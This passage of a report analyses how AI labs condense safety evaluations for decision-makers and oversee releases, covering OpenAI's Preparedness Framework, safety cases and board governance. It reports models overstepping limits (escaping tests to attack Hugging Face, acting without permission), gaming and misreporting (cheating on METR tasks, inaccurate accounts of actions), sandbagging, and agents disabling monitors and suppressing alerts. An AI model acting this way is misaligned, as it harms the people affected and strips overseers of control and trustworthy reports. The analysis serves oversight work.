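If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and any notable limitations. They also assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. Its recommendation goes to the company's leaders, who make the final decision.

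That is version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed a broader approach and would change the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* called this a rewrite. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by the start of December 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows that it was still using the old levels in November. However, it has added a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes.

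### What disappears on the way up

OpenAI tells staff to report "noteworthy observations" and "notable limitations", but version 2 doesn't require a sample size or an error range beside each score. A careful writer would include them anyway. A hurried one could leave out a good deal without breaking a rule:

| Step | What moves up | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | A score for each test | The tools and time the model had, and any runs that staff discarded |
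| Capabilities Report | Scores and noteworthy observations | The number of runs, and anything the writers didn't find noteworthy |
| Capability level | High, Critical or neither | How close the score was to the line, and how much of the decision was judgement |
| Safeguards Report | An assessment of residual risk | Whether the safeguards faced real attackers or staged ones, and what they don't cover |
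| Recommendation | Release, test more or add safeguards | Disagreement in the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair can decide for it |

Sometimes there is no report, because OpenAI applies the framework only to releases that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. Smaller models made from one that stayed below the High threshold normally need no extra safety measures. This avoids a lot of pointless testing, but an executive who has received no report should ask whether the model scored low or nobody tested it.

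Low scores can also end the inquiry too early, because the Safety Advisory Group may stop when every automated score is below its indicative threshold. If the automated tests miss a dangerous skill, only a deep dive is likely to find it, but low scores give nobody a reason to order one. OpenAI addresses this with periodic deep dives, which check that the automated tests still measure the right things. The Capabilities Report should therefore give the date and result of the most recent deep dive.

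Version 2 also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in decisions. A model just short of High now gets the same label as one nowhere near it, which is the same range compression that occurs in risk matrices. Critical has no upper limit either. OpenAI gives that rating to both its flagship model, Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Those numbers are much more useful to a decision-maker than the Critical label.

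Coverage is the easiest detail about safeguards to lose when condensing results. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI already monitored some of its research, but not every test in which models used tools, and The Next Web reports that no monitor was running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A monitor might catch 90 percent of bad behaviour in trials and still catch none in tests where it isn't switched on. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. That target measures only speed, so a Safeguards Report should also include how many violations the monitor misses.

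AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* preferred version 2 to its predecessor but objected that OpenAI didn't say how sure it must be that safeguards work, which made the framework "not much of a commitment" in substance. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for "sufficient". The Safety Advisory Group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. Two models with equally strong safeguards could therefore get different recommendations because a competitor released a model in between, and a reader who sees only "sufficiently minimized" wouldn't know that.

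### "Not shown", "not ruled out" and "met"

In early August 2026, OpenAI had new results from Astra, which it hadn't yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". On 1 September, after more evaluations, its *Path to Astra* said "we now believe Astra meets" the Critical threshold. A summary that gave the level as Critical on both dates would have hidden how much stronger the evidence had become.

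| Wording | What it tells the reader | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence that it is Critical" | Nothing, until the reader knows how hard anyone looked | Would these tests have detected it? |
| "We can't rule out that it is Critical" | The evidence fits both answers | Which test would settle it, and how long would that take? |
| "It meets the Critical threshold" | Specialists believe the model has the ability | Which results persuaded them, and does anyone disagree? |

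OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This cautious practice puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. But it means that a High or Critical rating can mean either that the model has demonstrated the capability or that OpenAI couldn't rule it out. Both cases may call for the same safeguards today, but another test is worth funding only in the second.

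The word "pass" can also mislead. In the same document, OpenAI writes that some evaluations can help rule out a new capability threshold, but that "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". A model passes such a test by succeeding at a task linked to the danger, so a pass is bad news. A director used to tests of relief valves would assume it is good news. Writers should avoid the word and state the result, for example "the model solved 48 of 100 hacking problems".

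Frameworks define "severe" harm differently. The Frontier Governance Framework includes any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework requires harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An accident that killed 200 people would count as severe only under the first definition, so an executive who reads that the risk of severe harm is low should check which definition the writer used.

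### Anthropic's case and Google DeepMind's alarm

The other leading companies condense their results in similar ways. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that all the policies it compared called for tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities and set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards proved inadequate. The companies differ more in what they write after a test result raises concern.

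*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Google DeepMind as saying that when a model reaches an "alert threshold", internal safety councils will review and approve a response plan. An alert prompts a review but doesn't show how severe the risk is. The main weakness of alerts is that an executive who hears of none can't tell whether the model scored just below the threshold or scored zero.

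Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a different approach to AI that might pursue its own goals, promising an "affirmative case" that would identify the most pressing risks and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. The policy it adopted in 2026 relies on Risk Reports. A statement of risk combines what the model can do, who might misuse it and how well the safeguards work, so it is closer to what a decision-maker needs than a statement of capability alone. But the overall judgement can stay the same from one report to the next when the model has become more dangerous and the safeguards have improved, so each report should also give the parts separately.

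### One model, three time horizons

Before anyone writes a report, someone has to decide what counts as a success. METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. To calculate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve like the one for the O-rings, with task length in place of temperature:

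ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the results. At the horizon p is one half, so the left side is zero and

t = 2^(a/b)

Because a/b is an exponent, the horizon doubles whenever a/b rises by one. If the odds of success fall by about 40 percent each time task length doubles, b is 0.5. A scoring change that triples the odds at every length, raising a 50 percent success rate to 75 percent, then multiplies the horizon by 4.6.

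In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task it can complete half the time. The model sometimes cheated, for example by exploiting a weakness in a test instead of doing the task. Evaluators can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. In a hypothetical set of ten attempts at a 16-hour task, four are honest successes, three are honest failures and three are cheats. The success rate is 40 percent if cheats count as failures, 57 percent if they are left out and 70 percent if they count as successes. The same ten runs can therefore put the horizon below 16 hours under the first method and above it under the other two.

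METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. It said that none of these figures was robust. A board paper that gave only one of them would mislead the board, even if it quoted METR accurately.

The best figure depends on the decision. A customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should look at the lowest figure. Someone worried about a dangerous ability should give more weight to the higher ones, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly. The cheating is also a finding in itself, and an alarming one if the company plans to let the model work unsupervised. A release paper should therefore give all three figures, with the scoring rule for each, and report the share of runs with cheating on a separate line.

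### Three bad runs in 200

Suppose a company has built an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to manage e-mail and files for small businesses. Before release, its staff test the agent on 200 simulated office tasks. In three of them, the agent does something the user hasn't approved. It deletes a folder in one, changes who can open a file in another, and logs in to an account with a saved password in the third.

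Three in 200 is 1.5 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent, so the agent meets the company's 5 percent limit even at the upper end.

The company expects customers to give the agent 10,000 tasks a day. At that scale, 1.5 percent means about 150 unauthorised actions a day, with a range of 31 to 430. The 5 percent limit would allow 500. Whoever chose the limit may have been thinking of ten bad runs in a test, so the decision-makers should see the daily figure before they accept that meeting the limit is good enough.

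Evaluators also had to use their judgement. In a fourth run, the agent asked for permission to send an e-mail and then sent it before the user had answered. One evaluator calls this an unauthorised action and another a software fault. If it counts, the rate is 2 percent and the upper end of the interval rises to 5.04 percent. A company that applies its limit to the upper end would have to fail the agent because of one disputed e-mail. The decision shouldn't depend on which evaluator prevails, but the people making it should know how close the result was.

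The conditions of the test matter even more. Staff stopped every run after 20 minutes, though customers may let the agent work for two hours. If the danger is the same in every 20 minutes, the chance of at least one unauthorised action in a two-hour task is

1 − 0.985⁶ = 0.087

or 8.7 percent. That is well above the limit and outside the interval from the tests, which covers only the luck of the sample.

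The company also has a monitor, a second AI model that tries to stop unauthorised actions. In trials, it stopped 45 of the 50 that staff staged, or 90 percent. If it did as well with customers, about 15 of the 150 unauthorised actions a day would get through. That number could be as low as 1 if both estimates are at their best, or as high as 94 if both are at their worst.

### The page that goes to the decision-maker

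The agent also took an automated cybersecurity test of 100 problems and solved 48. The company's indicative threshold for High capability is 50. A score of 48 in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 38 and 58 percent, so the agent may well be above the line. A useful release page would put all this together:

> We recommend releasing the agent to 5 percent of customers on 15 March, provided outside experts first rule out High cyber capability, which will take them two weeks. The alternatives are releasing it to all customers on 1 March or waiting for the next version, and we need your decision by Friday. In 3 of 200 simulated tasks (1.5 percent), the agent did something the user hadn't approved. It deleted a folder, changed a file permission and used a saved password. The true rate could be 0.3 to 4.3 percent, which is within our 5 percent limit, but evaluators disagree about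 a fourth task, and counting it would put the upper end just over the limit. With 10,000 tasks a day, we would expect about 150 unauthorised actions a day, and possibly as few as 31 or as many as 430. Our monitor stopped 45 of 50 actions that our staff staged. If it does as well with customers, about 15 a day would get past it in a full release and about one a day in a limited one. The agent also solved 48 of 100 cyber problems, which is too close to our threshold of 50 to rule out High capability, and we haven't yet done a deeper study. Our main doubt is that we stopped each test after 20 minutes. The rate of unauthorised actions could be several times higher in longer tasks, so we would limit customers to 20 minutes for now. We will change this recommendation if the experts can't rule out High capability, or if the agent attempts more than 150 unauthorised actions in any week of the limited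 release, which would put the rate above the range we found.

The last paragraph reflects OpenAI's requirement that its own justifications include the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. The figure of 150 a week comes from the tests. A limited release means 3,500 tasks a week, and 4.3 percent of that is about 150.

An equally fluent writer could produce this from the same results:

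> The agent performed well in its safety evaluations. It took unauthorised actions in only 1.5 percent of tests, well within our 5 percent limit, and our monitor adds further protection. We found no evidence of High cyber capability. We recommend a full release on 1 March.

It would be hard to discipline anyone for writing this page, because the rate is correct, the monitor does add protection, and the cyber score was below the threshold. But "only" and "comfortably" are opinions, and the page uses "no evidence" to describe a near miss that nobody followed up. It also leaves out the sample size, the daily total, the 20-minute limit and the disputed run, and it gives the decision-maker no options.

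A chair who receives the short version can expose most of the problem by asking three questions: "Out of how many?", "How many a day is that?" and "What would you have seen if the answer were yes?" The third question is for the claim about cyber capability, and an honest answer would be that a High model might easily have scored 48.

### A fixed line or an overall judgement

When staff set a threshold before they know the result, an executive who wants to launch can't easily decide afterwards that it was too strict. Outsiders can check whether the company kept to the threshold, and a junior evaluator can cite it without having to win a debate with her boss.

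But the threshold has to trigger action. NASA kept flying even after an O-ring had eroded far beyond its calculated limit. Most capability thresholds are also less fixed than they look. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and two experts could disagree about what is reasonable. One of its two Critical definitions for AI research is more exact, requiring a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But the company could confirm this only after it had already had the dangerous model for months.

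The argument for using overall judgement is that the tests are imperfect. A model may score well because it saw similar problems in training. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or recognise the test and behave unusually well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has advised developers to track how often models notice they are being tested and to set limits that block further progress. Specialists who know about such problems shouldn't have to treat a score of 49 as safe and a score of 50 as unsafe. With Astra, expert assessments helped persuade OpenAI to take the more cautious view.

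OpenAI bases its determinations on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This standard would allow a wise decision to distrust a low score but also a convenient decision to ignore a high one, and the people making the judgement work for a company that wants to release the model.

The sensible compromise is to require more justification for overriding a score when the override makes a model look safer. Specialists should be free to treat a model as having crossed a risk threshold even when its score is below it. To treat a model as safe when its score is above the threshold, they should have to explain why in writing, show the original score beside their conclusion, and get agreement from someone outside the project. A faulty test can then delay a release by a few weeks, but a persuasive executive can't quietly get a model's High rating removed.

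OpenAI has recently suggested a more mechanical threshold for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, that companies should have to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed an agreed level. They would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations:

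perplexity = exp(−average of ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

A perplexity limit would be easy to state and hard to reinterpret. But perplexity doesn't directly measure weapons or hacking capabilities, so it is even further removed from the harm than an automated test of laboratory skills. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code. Like VaR, perplexity could be a useful early signal that something has changed, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of how bad things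 could get.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case begins with the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, then sets out the argument and evidence for it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the usual report lists test results and leaves the reader to draw a conclusion. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

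For the office agent, a short safety case might look like this:

```
CLAIM: A four-week limited release poses no unacceptable risk
 |
 +-- 1. The agent rarely acts without approval
 |      Evidence: 3 of 200 simulated tasks
 |      Assumes:  real tasks resemble ours and end within 20 minutes
 |
 +-- 2. The monitor stops most of the actions it does attempt
 |      Evidence: 45 of 50 staged actions
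 |      Assumes:  the monitor runs on every task, and real
 |                actions are no harder to spot than staged ones
 |
 +-- 3. Customers can undo the rest
        Evidence: we restored 20 of 20 deleted folders from backup
        Assumes:  the damage stays inside the customer's own files
```

The third assumption is false. A customer can restore a deleted folder, but if the agent logs in to an account with a saved password and sends out what it finds, a backup can't undo the disclosure. The numbers on the release page are all correct, but they don't show this gap. People notice it only when someone has to explain why the remaining actions don't matter. The company could close the gap by denying the agent access to saved passwords, which would probably improve safety more than running another hundred tests.

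The case also has no branch for cyber capability, because the experts haven't finished their study. A reader should look for missing branches first, since writers tend to check the argument they made more carefully than they check for omissions.

OpenAI's Safeguards Report contains some of what a release recommendation needs. Version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework lists claims that staff might make about malicious users, for example that they can't get the model to help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It also lists claims about the model itself, such as that it can't act alone or that it reliably follows instructions. For each plausible known route to severe harm, staff have to show that at least one claim addresses it. Covering only known routes is a limitation, because before July 2026 a break-in at Hugging Face might not have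 been on anyone's list.

People who write a safety case already believing the system is safe will be tempted to collect only the evidence that supports that belief. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A company can counter this bias by paying someone outside the project to argue, from the same test results, that the system is unsafe.

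Some difficulties are specific to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines an argument about two hazards, a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction and one with "deceptive alignment", meaning that it only appears to share its developers' aims. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against the second hazard, because a deceptive model would also behave well in them. The branches of the argument may also fail together. In the office agent's case, a model that hid its intentions could defeat both the evaluators and the monitor, so claims 1 and 2 may not be separate defences.

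In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express, and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, seven weeks later, OpenAI listed them among the processes it had introduced. It had enough time to adopt the safety case format but probably hadn't solved the problems it had described.

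A full safety case can run to hundreds of pages, so someone will have to condense that too. The release page should give the main claim, the branches of the argument that support it, the assumption the writers trust least, and the name of the person checking that assumption. For the office agent, the least trusted assumption would have been the one about saved passwords.

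## How AI companies' leaders and boards decide on releases

A release page can stop a dangerous launch only if it reaches someone with the authority to block it. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives normally decide whether to release a model, and outside directors depend on them for much of what they know about the decision. The companies publish their rules for these decisions in some detail, but very little about how they applied them to a particular model.

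### Who advises, who decides and who can delay

OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes how management briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until management has dealt with safety concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, headed Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when OpenAI announced these arrangements, so at least one member could question the evaluations in detail. The committee also hears from OpenAI's safety and security teams, so it doesn't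 rely only on the executives responsible for the launch.

In 2025 California and Delaware made the committee's role a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, describes the California agreement as binding. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

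The board committee's power to delay a release is a weaker check than a requirement that it approve each one, which would prevent any launch until its members had looked at the evidence. When the committee can only object, a launch goes ahead unless someone notices a problem in time. In November 2026 OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development, but it said only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee.

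The other two companies set out different arrangements in their 2025 policies:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports, and those who review them | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils at Google DeepMind or Google |
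| What the board receives | A briefing on major releases | The decision and the report behind it, before the company goes ahead | The policy gives Alphabet's board no specific role |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its safety policy. Members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in it and can elect a majority of its directors. Under the 2025 policy, the Trust received the same report as the board but had no vote on releases. An executive who misled the Trust would still have been misleading the people who can elect most of the board. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around its Risk Reports.

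Of the three, Anthropic's 2025 rule gave directors the best chance of spotting a bad summary, because they received the underlying report along with the decision. A briefing can be just as informative only if directors ask for what the presenter left out.

### What leaders knew about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's leaders therefore seem to have gone about a week without knowing that their company had caused the attack.

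It is disputed whether people below them had seen warnings. California sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had been escaping the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If staff missed the signs, they could not have reported them to leaders, and OpenAI needed better monitoring. That would not have helped if someone saw the signs and did nothing.

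California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of an incident. If the complaint is right, a director who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have known about only a third of the cases, though nobody outside the company knows which figure the board had.

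OpenAI's response is better documented. The company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused some training for two weeks. It estimated that its wider monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

One change at OpenAI gave teams the authority to pause work without first consulting an executive. When a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue.

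On 20 September another model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT Home (2026). OpenAI has also built a system that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

Fast alerts are of little use if a model can switch them off. According to the Associated Press, the lawsuit cites OpenAI's early October report that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An executive who has received no alerts should therefore ask for separate evidence that the monitor was running.

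OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't give the date Altman or the Safety and Security Committee first heard about the incident. That date would show how quickly bad news reaches the company's leaders.

### Did OpenAI break up its Preparedness team?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

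OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and explained that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added the denial. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle different risks, so they may disagree mainly about whether that still counts as a Preparedness team. The claim that OpenAI disbanded the team remains unconfirmed.

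It matters more to a decision-maker whether anyone still sees all the results together. OpenAI says Jain does. But a model might fall just below the thresholds for both cyber and biological risk, and the owner of each area could reasonably report that it had not reached the threshold. Someone has to be responsible for telling the chief executive about both near misses.

### GPT-6 Astra: rated Critical, released with limits

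On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded from its first results that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The next day it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of its ability to exploit known security flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI staff gathered stronger evidence. They built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model Critical.

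A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release, but it doesn't forbid a release. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It offered the model widely but at first limited access to its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with more security specialists to follow.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might stop some of the remaining 8.5 percent. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of trials. If there were 50, the true rate for Astra could still be as high as about 6 percent by the rule of three.

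OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses.

A restricted release was sensible on this evidence, because most customers don't need to find unknown security flaws. But OpenAI declared the safeguards adequate just 25 days after its first warning, and it was judging its own work on a product it wanted to sell.

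### GPT-6.1 Astra: more persistent, less honest

Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company had planned to release the model in October and confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

The new model was better at finishing complex tasks and showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. But it carried on without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour in it than in its predecessor.

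The model's greater persistence may be connected to its overstepping of limits. A model that pushes through obstacles finishes more tasks, but it may also treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get around. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." OpenAI gave up the gain in persistence, at least for now, and said it would investigate why the model had become worse at staying within its limits.

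Poor honesty is a particularly good reason to delay a model's release. If a model exceeds its instructions but reports this, the customer can often undo the damage. If it misreports what it did, the customer may not know there is anything to undo, and the company can't fully trust the model's account of its own tests.

The decision shows that a safety result can stop a commercial release at OpenAI, but not who had the power to stop it. It came eight days after the September incident, when the company was under heavy public pressure, so it isn't strong evidence of what OpenAI would do under less pressure.

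### What nobody outside has seen

OpenAI publishes system cards but not the internal reports or the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations for either model. Its announcement about Astra uses "we" throughout. Readers can't tell whether the advisers agreed, whether Altman changed their recommendation, or whether the board's committee saw the evidence before 1 September or heard about the decision afterwards.

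The gap is wider for GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the news reports include neither the bar nor the model's scores. The model may have missed a fixed limit, or senior staff may have felt uneasy about the results. Either could be a good reason to wait, but only a limit set in advance would let outsiders check whether OpenAI treats the next model the same way.

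In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. If OpenAI follows this rule, its leaders will have a fuller argument to read, but the public won't know whether they read it.

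### Directors and staff who say they weren't heard

The best-known complaint comes from Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. In May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that an outside law firm had found that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding doesn't show whether anyone told the directors about ChatGPT before its launch.

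Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned the same month. He wrote that he had reached a "breaking point" with OpenAI's leaders over the company's priorities, and that the company paid too little attention to safety. Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were aware of the risks and that OpenAI had helped pioneer examining AI systems for catastrophic threats, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* recounts. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressed to finish safety tests of GPT-4o in a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

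Toner and Leike had both fallen out with the company's leaders, so their accounts call for some caution. But the replies mostly defended OpenAI's general record and did not rebut the specific complaints. OpenAI announced the committee's power to delay releases in September 2024, after all three complaints. That power addresses Toner's complaint if management briefs the committee early enough, but it does less for staff who think they have too little time to test.

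### What companies must now report

| Rule | Inside the company | To outsiders | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company assigns oversight of severe risks to a board committee or another suitable body | A report on each covered model by the time of release, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Staff can report dangers anonymously, and directors receive these reports at least quarterly | A public report with each new model, and reports of critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Binding, with fines |
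| White House accord | A board committee and internal controls | An outside auditor | Voluntary |

OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing severe risks under the EU code. It also promises to write down its reasons for accepting a model's risks, and to decide at least every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. The six-month check helps because a model may become riskier after the release meeting, when the company connects it to new tools.

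The California law gives directors a source of bad news that doesn't depend on management's summary. But its definition of a critical incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe, so some of the 80 incidents in the lawsuit might not have been reportable. The law also doesn't require an outside audit, only that a developer disclose how far it used outside evaluators.

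The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, includes an auditor. A company that ignored its auditor would violate the accord but would not break the law.

### Company control or independent review?

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems.

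Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

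The terms for publishing are better. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

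The case for company control is that insiders know the models best and can act quickly. OpenAI paused work on Astra within a day of concluding that it might be Critical, while a four-month assessment would have ended long after the release. Outside reviewers can also miss things, especially when the company chooses what they see. Finally, someone has to be accountable for the decision, and it is easier to establish who that is when one executive makes it.

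The executive who decides on a release also bears the commercial cost of waiting. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether rivals applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed early training of new models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. Companies can delay voluntarily, but delays are harder to sustain when a company can't verify what its competitors are doing. Independent reviewers who applied the same standards to every company would reduce that problem.

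Leaders should keep the release decision, but they shouldn't control all the evidence that the board sees. Before a model rated High or Critical is released, an outside assessor should send a short opinion directly to the board's committee, stating what she had time to check and what she couldn't see. The release should not go ahead until the committee records that it has read the opinion. NASA's Technical Authorities have similar independence, with their own reporting line to the agency's leadership.

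The company could then publish a short record without revealing anything useful to an attacker:

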